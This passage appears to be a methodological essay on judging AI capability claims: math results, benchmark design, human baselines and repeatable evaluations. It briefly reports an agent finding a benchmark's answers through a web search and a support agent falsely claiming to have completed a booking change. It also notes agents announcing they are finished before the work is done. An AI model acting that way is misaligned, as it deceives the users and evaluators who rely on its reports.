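Epoch AI faced the same difficulty with a solution to one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, its list of unsolved problems. One of the solution's authors judged it practically impossible to distinguish sharply between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch decided not to count the problem as solved by AI. This rule is sensible for measuring what models do unaided, but it excludes work in which a model may have been indispensable.

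Finally, the model may have found an answer that already existed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that this was a serious misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site had listed as open because he didn't know of the papers. Weil deleted the post.

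Finding an obscure paper that answers a question is useful, and in some of these cases specialists had missed the paper. This is evidence that a model can search the literature, but people had read the announcement as evidence that it could do new mathematics. Checking the proofs wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the proofs were correct.

### When one success is enough

For some tasks, one can check the product directly, however many tries it took. The Jacobian conjecture is a very clear case. It concerns maps that turn a few numbers into the same quantity of new numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian, a determinant computed from a map's derivatives, shows whether one can undo the map close to any given point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, one can undo the map everywhere, so two different inputs could never give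 the same output.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Claude Fable model. He did so in a very casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. Terence Tao wrote out the map on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the three inputs renamed x, y and z, its three outputs are:

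- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian of this map is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. For example, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input. The determinant takes longer to compute by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it immediately.

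Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the Jacobian have to vanish, while a general degree-seven polynomial map of this kind has only 120 adjustable numbers in each output. He thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the map in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Others had published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

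The mathematics is equally valid whether Fable needed one try or a million, but the number of tries would affect an estimate of how often it makes discoveries like this and at what price. The check also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. The announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

The unit distance problem shows that a self-checking result needn't be a short formula. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a suitably arranged square grid was close to the best possible, with a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n to some fixed power greater than 1.

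A reader can't verify this proof with a few lines of arithmetic, but OpenAI published the result together with a paper by nine outside mathematicians who had verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, also traced crucial ideas in it to other people's earlier work. So the proof drew heavily on known techniques, as most human proofs do, although the result was new.

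About a month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI picked an easy problem and called it important afterwards. According to vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom included it partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy ones nobody had tried. He was also one of the nine mathematicians who checked the proof. OpenAI found the result while evaluating an unreleased model on open problems, so there may well have been many failures, but they wouldn't weaken the proof.

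Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose can be checked only if experts have time to read them. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second First Proof problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The Sociable reports that when the First Proof team tested publicly available models, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A reader who saw only those two would have trusted the next proof far too much.

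A Lean proof removes most of the need for expert reading, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems.

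This is easier to confirm for some results than for others. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. OpenAI had by then withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 across the whole release, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

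Cheap and reliable checking also makes pass@k a practical measure of what a user can get. If each attempt at a proof costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, a correct proof costs $2,000 on average, and the checking program throws out the failures. A model that writes a sound legal memo 5% of the time is much less useful, because a lawyer has to read about 20 memos to find a sound one and might pick the wrong one.

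### Restoring the denominator

Even a correct result doesn't show how often a model succeeds, because that also depends on how many problems it tried. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without reaching a solution. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had mentioned failed attempts on other problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

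The missing number affects the price per solution as well as the success rate. Ten solutions for $2,000 is $200 each. But if the model solved 5% of the problems it tried, and each failure cost as much as a success, each solution cost about $4,000. That would still be very cheap for a problem open for more than a decade.

OpenAI did better in October, when it said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems at about 4,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI released the prompts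 for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this for the rest.

The rate also depends on what counts as a solution. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems give a rate of about 9%, but Leech and colleagues report that only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which lowers it to about 6%. OpenAI's best-known result in the release, on the zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure and probably took far more computing. It shows something the model can do, but shouldn't count towards the rate for three-hour attempts.

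A developer that reports how many problems its model attempted has still chosen those problems. It loses that choice when someone else compiles the list by a rule that ignores which problems a model has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The other 68 problems stay in the count, and a developer can't improve the figure by solving obscure problems outside the top 100.

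| Problems | Who chose them | Resolved | Tried or listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August release | OpenAI | 10 | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | 372 (about 234 in full) | About 4,000 | 9% (6% in full) |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, soon after the August release | Epoch AI | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Most-discussed open problems, six months to December | djbinder, by mentions in papers | 32 | 100 | 32% |

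These percentages can't be used to rank models, because the problems differ in difficulty and the effort behind the attempts differs even more. A famous problem attracts many people, several companies and their best unreleased models, so djbinder's 32% measures how fast mathematics is progressing now that it has AI, not the chance that a given model will solve a given problem. Any ranking of problems by mentions also needs to use papers from before the solutions appeared, because a solved problem attracts new mentions.

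A fixed list can also test other suspicions about selection. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same AI share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372. A reader who knew only the Jacobian and unit distance results, both counterexamples, might think that AI is mainly good at finding exceptions. Since two quite different collections agree, that impression probably came from which results drew attention.

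A published list of failures records what particular models couldn't do on a particular date, and others can use it to see when that changes. OpenAI's model had failed on the Millennium Prize problems by August 2026. As djbinder recounts, Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20 with internal Claude models.

Counting failed attempts can make a seemingly cheap result look expensive. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* cites an effort that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for "a few hundred dollars per problem". If that is the cost of attempting each problem, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or more than $10,000.

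### AI-written papers in peer review

Some developers test whether AI can do research by submitting AI-written papers to a conference. Independent reviewers, who usually don't know who or what wrote a paper, judge the work instead of the developer. But the developer still decides which papers to submit and which decisions to announce.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and the reviewers of an accepted paper have no way of knowing about the other 19.

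Chance also plays a large part in acceptance decisions. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a result is correct than a proof that anyone can check. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line. Reviewers with a few hours may not find out whether an AI-written result is correct or new.

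Sakana AI was much more open than most about its number of attempts when it tested its AI Scientist-v2 system in 2025. It arranged the experiment with the organisers of a workshop at the ICLR conference and disclosed that it had submitted three papers, so readers could see that one of the three had scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew that paper, as agreed beforehand.

Sakana said it had chosen the three papers from a larger batch for their quality and variety. It also said that workshops of this kind accept about 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% for the main conference, and that it judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. One acceptance in three is below the usual workshop rate, though three papers are far too few to establish a rate. The experiment showed that an AI-written paper could pass a real review, but it was weak evidence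 that the system could regularly produce good research.

Intology's Zochi system had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers. A reply to reviewers can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, so the acceptance doesn't show how Zochi would have done alone.

A developer could fix much of this by registering the number of submissions before the reviews come back and publishing every decision, though the decisions would still be noisy. Kirgis and colleagues prefer to have researchers grade an agent's work on the same question as their own unpublished paper. This gives up blind review, but the judges know the subject well.

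### What to ask of a demonstration

It saves time to ask the questions that could invalidate a claim before the ones that would only limit it.

1. **What did the model receive, and what did it return?** Look for the exact prompt and the unedited output. If there is only a video, assume that the task may have been easier than it looks.
2. **Has anyone independent checked the product?** For a formal proof, this includes checking that the statement is the right one. For software, compare the result with what the client or user originally asked for.
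3. **Did the answer already exist?** Ask a specialist, and search for it. A label such as "open" or "unsolved" may only mean that the person keeping the list hasn't seen a solution.
4. **What did people do along the way?** Hints, feedback, repairs and choosing between drafts all count. If nobody can separate the human part, credit the result to the team.
5. **Who chose the task, and when?** An outsider's choice made before the attempt is best. If the developer chose it, find out what it was chosen from.
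6. **How many tries were there, on this task and on others?** If the developer doesn't say, consider what a try costs. Twenty hidden tries are likely enough for a paragraph of text, and much less likely for a project like the $20,000 C compiler.
7. **What did all the tries cost, including the failures?** Divide the total by the number of successes. For a result that others can check, this is often the number a prospective user most needs.

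## Choosing the tasks

Before choosing tasks, an evaluator should write down what the test measures and what a success or failure would show. Otherwise, it is easy to claim more than the test supports once the scores are known. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for work tasks, an evaluation has to define the delegated work, the criteria for accepting it and the evidence that the agent has completed it.

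### One task, two statements

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of everyday requests to personal assistants. In one task, the user wants a restaurant for tonight and a short note naming the choice, the near-misses and the exact files that settled the budget and timing. The agent gets 180 files, some of them misleading. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has hired it for the evening.

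Here are two statements of what this task measures:

- *Vague:* "This tests whether an agent is a good personal assistant."
- *Usable:* "This tests whether an agent, working without help from 180 files of mixed reliability, can choose a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the choice. A pass means that the user could check the note and act on it. A failure means that the note broke at least one of nine requirements. It doesn't mean that the restaurant was wrong."

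In 846 attempts by 19 models, agents chose the right restaurant 828 times (98%) but met all nine requirements only 220 times (26%). In 518 attempts, the only fault was a missing source. Someone working from the vague statement could publish either percentage as the result.

The vague statement also leads readers to guess at causes. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc and colleagues (2026) took similar figures as a sign that agents can find the right information and then lose it before they answer, but they acknowledge that the counts can't show which files an agent read. An agent that guessed the restaurant would get the same grade as one that read everything but didn't cite it.

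The statement should also cover whether the method matters. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) sets professional tasks, about a third of which designate graphical software as the main tool. Agents often wrote scripts instead of using that software. This is fine if the question is whether an agent can deliver the product, but it is a problem for a firm that wants to know whether an agent can operate the design program its staff use.

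### Four sources of tasks

An evaluator can model tasks on what people already ask of AI systems, collect projects that professionals have finished, have agents rebuild existing software, or use problems whose answers nobody has published. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild existing software. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of unsolved mathematical problems.

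| Source of tasks | Example | Size | Best score, with date | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to assistants | ShellBench | 100 tasks | 66.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) | Common requests, with complications added |
| Professional projects | Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | Digital work with a checkable product |
| Existing programs | MirrorCode | 25 programs | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7, at launch in June 2026) | Exact specifications, and code that models may have memorised |
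| Unpublished answers | FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 problems | 3 solved (soon after August 2026) | Problems that people have failed to solve |

Only the ShellBench score covers models from the end of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Agents' Last Exam among the model's state-of-the-art results, so the 24% score is probably out of date. The MirrorCode figure comes from The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Whether it can be compared with a newer figure depends on the test conditions, as Epoch AI warns that scores on its leaderboard and in its paper aren't directly comparable. The leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while most attempts in the paper had 1 billion.

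Koc and colleagues began with 10,456,576 requests to assistants from users who had agreed to share them. They sorted the requests into groups by similarity and had GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 from each of the 250 largest groups. It found 233 groups coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each. Developers then built tasks from these scenarios, inventing the files and simulated apps, and each task was reviewed by four people other than the developer who built it.

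This ties the tasks to things people actually want, which an evaluator inventing tasks could easily miss. But the 100 tasks are modelled on real requests rather than taken from them, and unusual requests fell outside the largest groups. Koc notes that most tasks contain a complication, such as outdated records or malicious instructions, and the reviewers also took difficulty into account. GPT-6.2 Astra's top score of two-thirds therefore probably understates how well it would do on everyday requests.

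GPT-6.1 Sol, which helped to build and screen the tasks, also graded most of them and came third among the models tested. It is hard to say which way this biases its score. A model may do better on its own scenarios and grade its own answers generously, but screening out tasks that were too easy for it would lower its score. Parsewave, the company whose method the developers followed, has also used that method to make training tasks for leading AI labs, so some of the models may have been trained on very similar tasks.

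To collect professional projects, Sun and colleagues started from the US government's classification of occupations, removed sectors whose core work isn't digital, and divided the rest into 55 fields. They worked with more than 250 experts, and contributors submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The organisers rejected single actions, such as applying a colour filter to a video. They preferred whole jobs, such as moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

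The breadth is valuable, but not everyone agrees that it is the right goal. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by occupation or share of GDP, because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few areas. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. *JobBench* (2026) draws its 130 tasks from 35 occupations that have high economic exposure to AI and whose workers say they want to delegate work.

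Kan and colleagues' rule suits someone tracking the most expensive models, if their forecast is right. It would be a poor basis for a claim about office work in general. Agents' Last Exam is a better basis for such a claim because it includes some tasks from each field, though it may not give common jobs more weight than rare ones.

Sun and colleagues report a headline average pass rate below 1% on the hardest of three tiers, but they describe that tier as the workflows on which most agents score zero. If they used agents' results to fill the tier, that selection partly explains the low score.

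In a MirrorCode task, the agent writes its own version of an existing program. It can run the original, read its documentation and see some of the tests, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the tests on average. Because the original program's output is the correct answer, nobody has to write a marking scheme, and the tasks can be very long. One attempt on a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600.

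The pass mark is strict. The best attempts to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which formally counts as a failure. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, and the failure is not good evidence that models can't rebuild gotree.

MirrorCode's main weakness is that few clients can give a programmer a perfect working example of what they want. It is also limited to programs that run from a command line. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) extends the idea to web and mobile apps. The agent sees only the screen, explores by clicking and typing, and builds a replica that must support a hidden list of workflows. Neither benchmark scores how easily another programmer could maintain the code.

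Models have probably also seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, but it may have helped with some.

Recall can also vary greatly from one program to the next, so an average over a benchmark may hide it. *ReproBAIT* (2026) had agents recreate three biological AI tools from their published papers, or from just the abstracts. A language model then searched the run logs for details that the agents could only have remembered. It found clear signs of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive signs in another 17. Of those 24 attempts, 17 were to recreate the same tool.

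An answer that nobody has published can't have leaked into the training data. The mathematicians who posed the ten First Proof problems had an unpublished proof for each one, so they also knew that it was solvable and could compare a model's answer with the proof.

Solving an open problem is much more impressive, but failing to solve one shows very little, since human experts have failed too and the problem may have no solution of the required kind. Lists of open problems also get harder as AI improves, because models solve the easier ones first and new lists are drawn from what remains. The success rate could therefore fall from one year to the next even as the models get better.

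### The cost of choosing checkable tasks

Tasks that a program can score are easy to grade and their results are hard to dispute, but they aren't a fair sample of work. Under their admission rules, for example, Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing objective to check. In their improved version, the task is to reproduce an existing game in a named program, so that software can compare the maps, characters and events with the original.

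The new task is easier to score, but the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good game, so even an accurate score would not be a measure of game design.

This kind of selection can change a success rate. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks it might give to an agent. A program can check 40 of them, such as reconciling accounts. The other 60, such as writing a proposal for a difficult client, need human judgement.

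| Tasks | Number | Agent's success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Need human judgement | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| All | 100 | 56% | 56 |

An evaluator who keeps only the checkable tasks will report a success rate of 80%, although the agent can do only 56% of the firm's work. Leaving out the other tasks can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a new model, trained heavily on checkable tasks, succeeds on 95% of those and 42% of the others. The reported score rises by 15 points, but the success rate across all the tasks rises by only about 7, to 63%.

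The filter does harm only if agents are better at checkable tasks than at uncheckable ones. We should expect this gap, because checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on. Checkable tasks can still be hard, and every agent in the original study of Agents' Last Exam failed most of the tasks it tried.

The firm could reduce the error fairly cheaply by having an expert grade the agent's work on 12 of the 60 judgement tasks, picked at random. If the agent succeeded on 5, or 42%, the estimate for all the work would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 42%, or about 57%. Twelve tasks leave a wide margin of error, but a rough estimate for most of the firm's work is more useful than a precise one for only the part that is easy to score.

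Benchmark builders often apply a second filter with the opposite effect, by dropping tasks that models already solve easily. After both filters, a score of 60% could correspond to a much higher or much lower success rate on real work, but the score can still be useful for comparing models.

### Timing people

A common way to measure a task's difficulty is to hire people to do it and record how long they take. This human baseline is more informative than calling a task hard, and it doesn't define difficulty by what current models fail to do. Estimates of time horizons depend on it.

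A task's measured length depends heavily on who does it and what they already know. In a small experiment described in METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore count as a task of 2.5 to 9 hours.

The contractor's time is the fairer comparison for an agent that has never seen the code, while the maintainer's time is closer to the time the employer would save. Researchers should therefore report the baseline participants' experience in the field, their familiarity with the project, and the instructions and tools they had. They should also report how the participants were paid, since someone on an hourly rate has little reason to hurry.

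Leaving out failed human attempts makes a task look shorter, especially when it is so hard that only the fastest people finish. In METR's study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR based its time estimates mainly on the successes. Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish in 4, 5 and 6 hours, and two give up after 10. The successful engineers average 5 hours, but the other two would have needed more than 10 hours each, which would bring the average for all five above 7. The evaluator should at least publish how many people failed and when they stopped. If fewer than half fail, the median over everyone is a good choice. In this example it is 6 hours, however long the two who gave up would have taken.

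Long baselines are also expensive. Epoch AI estimates rebuilding gotree would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and an assumed $100 an hour, timing one engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, and a sensible baseline needs several engineers. Claude Opus 4.7 did the work in 14 hours for $251.

Epoch understandably estimated the human time instead of measuring it, but the estimate is so wide that the model could have been anywhere from 6 to nearly 50 times as fast as a person. Epoch's figures support the claim that models can do projects that would take a person weeks, but not a precise claim about speed. An evaluator who can't afford long baselines could ask experts to estimate the times for all the tasks, time people on some of the shorter ones, and publish how far off the estimates were.

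### Private and refreshed tasks

Publishing every task makes leaks and targeted training much more likely, so benchmark builders usually keep some private. Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks, and Koc and colleagues chose 20 of their 100 for release, but 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs are public.

Outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes, and benchmark builders do make mistakes, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro show. The restaurant task is one of the 20 that Koc and colleagues released, so anyone can read its nine requirements and decide whether an agent should fail for choosing the right restaurant without naming the right files. Nobody outside the project can do this for the other 80 tasks. Outsiders also can't check how the team grouped the original requests, because the requests are private to protect the users.

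Secrecy is also rarely complete. Testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to train on them.

A reasonable compromise is to choose the public tasks at random and report the public and private scores separately. If a new model does much better on the public tasks than older models' results would suggest, it may have been trained on them. The comparison needs a fair number of tasks of both kinds. MirrorCode's leaderboard includes only two private programs, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

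Refreshing the tasks limits the damage from leaks. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old public ones. Outsiders can then inspect the formerly private tasks, though only after people have used the scores. But models tested at different times may face different tasks, so a later model could score higher just because its tasks were easier.

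The cleanest remedy is to run the older models again on the new tasks. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of one attempt by a leading agent at $3 to $10, so testing 20 older agents once each on 150 new tasks would cost between $9,000 and $30,000. Some older models may no longer be available. A cheaper option is to keep a few tasks unchanged in every version and use them to link the scores, but those tasks will have had the most time to leak.

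## Making a task evaluation repeatable

Someone who doubts a published result can check it in three ways. They can rerun the same test with the same tasks, setup and grader. They can write a new test of the same ability and see whether the finding holds. Or they can redo the analysis from the original run logs, without running an agent.

If everything the agent touches is inside a sandbox, an evaluator can promise that a rerun will have the same conditions, though the score may differ because a language model's output is partly random. Nobody can promise that a new test will agree with the old one, but agreement would be better evidence than a rerun, which would repeat any mistake in the original tasks. Releasing the logs doesn't show whether the same thing would happen again, but it lets other people check what happened, even in something like the App Store run, which nobody can rerun under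 the same conditions.

Rerunning an early agent evaluation often gave different results. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reported widespread reproducibility problems in results on two popular benchmarks, HumanEval (short programming exercises) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Researchers had no standard for the scripts that ran the agents, and the resulting inconsistencies inflated accuracy estimates. The paper also found that calling a model several times could beat complicated agents on HumanEval at much lower cost, and it argued that every agent evaluation should therefore control for cost.

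### What to fix and report

A rerun needs a record of everything that could change the score:

- The model's exact version and settings. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize got 17.5% from GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the same scaffold.
- The scaffold, including its version and the instructions it gives the model.
- The tools. ARC Prize normally gives models no way to run code. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that did, the agent wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games, so ARC Prize treats those results as the work of the model and its tools together.
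- The starting files and records, and anything else the agent will find, such as unread messages.
- Network access. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search and found the answer there.
- Limits on time, money and steps. Evaluators should record the limit they actually used. The testing policy of ARC Prize caps a run at $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791.
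- The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best of them. Attempts that fail because a server crashed need a separate count, as in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.
- The stopping rule. Agents often stop early and announce that they have finished. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, had a second model review Gemini 3 Flash's work when it stopped and point out what remained to be done. The pass rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%.
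- The grader. For a program, this means the exact version of its checks, and for a judge model, the model's version and prompt.

### Containers and Inspect

A container is a package that includes a program and the files and other software it needs. An evaluator can start a fresh container for every attempt, so that no changes made by an earlier agent remain, and can cut off the container's internet access.

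Builders of computer-use tests have usually set up a virtual computer by hand and saved a snapshot of it. Aggarwal and colleagues object that nobody can inspect a snapshot to see how it was made, and that changing anything means repeating the manual work. Instead, they use one script to install the software, a second to load realistic data and settings, and a third to prepare the particular task. Other researchers can read the scripts and reuse the first two for many tasks.

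A script that installs LibreOffice without specifying a version may install a different one next year. The safest approach is to name exact versions in the scripts and keep a copy of the finished container.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles the rest of the setup. An Inspect task combines a dataset of instructions, a solver (which serves as the scaffold) and a scorer. The evaluator can limit messages, tokens and time, choose how many times to repeat each item, and run the agent's commands in a container. Inspect saves the configuration and the full transcript in a log. Another researcher can then rerun the task, swap in a different model, or apply a new scorer to the old log without running the agent again.

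Containers and Inspect can't hold the model constant, because it usually runs on its developer's servers. Two teams using Inspect with different solvers can also get different scores, so reporting only that Inspect was used leaves out most of the setup.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) illustrates how much work it takes to make long computer tasks repeatable. The benchmark, released in June, has 108 workflows that agents carry out on a desktop computer. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

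In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, and takes the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field from tutorials and official documentation and by trying the software, then drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own work. A second annotator checked every draft. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive, and tasks proposed by a language model often combined unrelated steps. The workflows are therefore realistic in many details, but most reflect what well-informed outsiders think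 a job involves.

The team then hosted its own versions of 31 sites, including email, banking and team chat, because real websites change their layout and block automated visitors. The team also controls the messages that arrive during a task. The "user" who answers the agent's questions is a language model given a fixed set of facts.

For grading, the team wrote about 27 checkpoints per task on average. These apply to the final state of the computer, so the agent can do the work in any order. Programs check most of them. Those graded by a judge model make up 11.5% of the total score and never more than half the score on any one task.

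Finally, the team audited each task. A coding agent wrote tests of the scoring, two people did the whole task, and several leading models attempted it. The auditors checked whether the grader would give undeserved credit or reject correct work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass. The team revised tasks with problems like this and removed those it couldn't fix.

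At launch, the leading models completed few tasks but got partial credit on many.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

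Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks when it could send several actions at once and 13.9% when it could not. The difference is only about five tasks, so some of it may be chance. GPT-5.5 always sent its actions in batches, so the fairer comparison is with Opus 4.7's 18.2%. Comparing it with the 13.9% would make the two models look almost equal.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported an OSWorld 2.0 score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. Anyone quoting the 72.6% needs to know whether it is the share of tasks completed or a score that includes partial credit. If it is the share completed, the best score more than tripled in under three months. If it includes partial credit, the gain was about 18 points.

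### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains why its test system, ThinkingBox, grades the records that an agent leaves behind. In its example, a traveller asks a support agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation might pass this run.

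The task starts with an empty list of requests and an open support ticket. To pass, the agent has to add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved, in either order, without changing anything else. A program compares the resulting database with the expected one. A judge model then decides, yes or no, whether the agent told the traveller that the room was subject to availability.

An exact comparison gives the same result every time, but it can be too strict. Unless the booking tool standardises the wording, an agent that wrote "quiet room, far from the lifts" could fail even though hotel staff would understand the request.

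ThinkingBox gives every attempt fresh copies of the tools and records, so mistakes in one attempt can't affect the next. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to run each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, so a single run of each would have made them look almost identical. But Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on about 25%.

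The two publications also report different average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.9% in Microsoft's article and 32.1% in Li and colleagues', with the same number of tasks and attempts. Each average covers 10,140 attempts, so if the setup had stayed the same, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 1.5 points. Li and colleagues' score is also lower in all five business areas. Something in the setup almost certainly changed, perhaps the model's settings, the instructions or the checks, but the scores alone don't show what. Readers could find out if each score came with a full record of the setup.

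### Whether a standard scaffold is fair

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize runs the games in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other, a provider adapter, uses the memory features the developer designed for that model.

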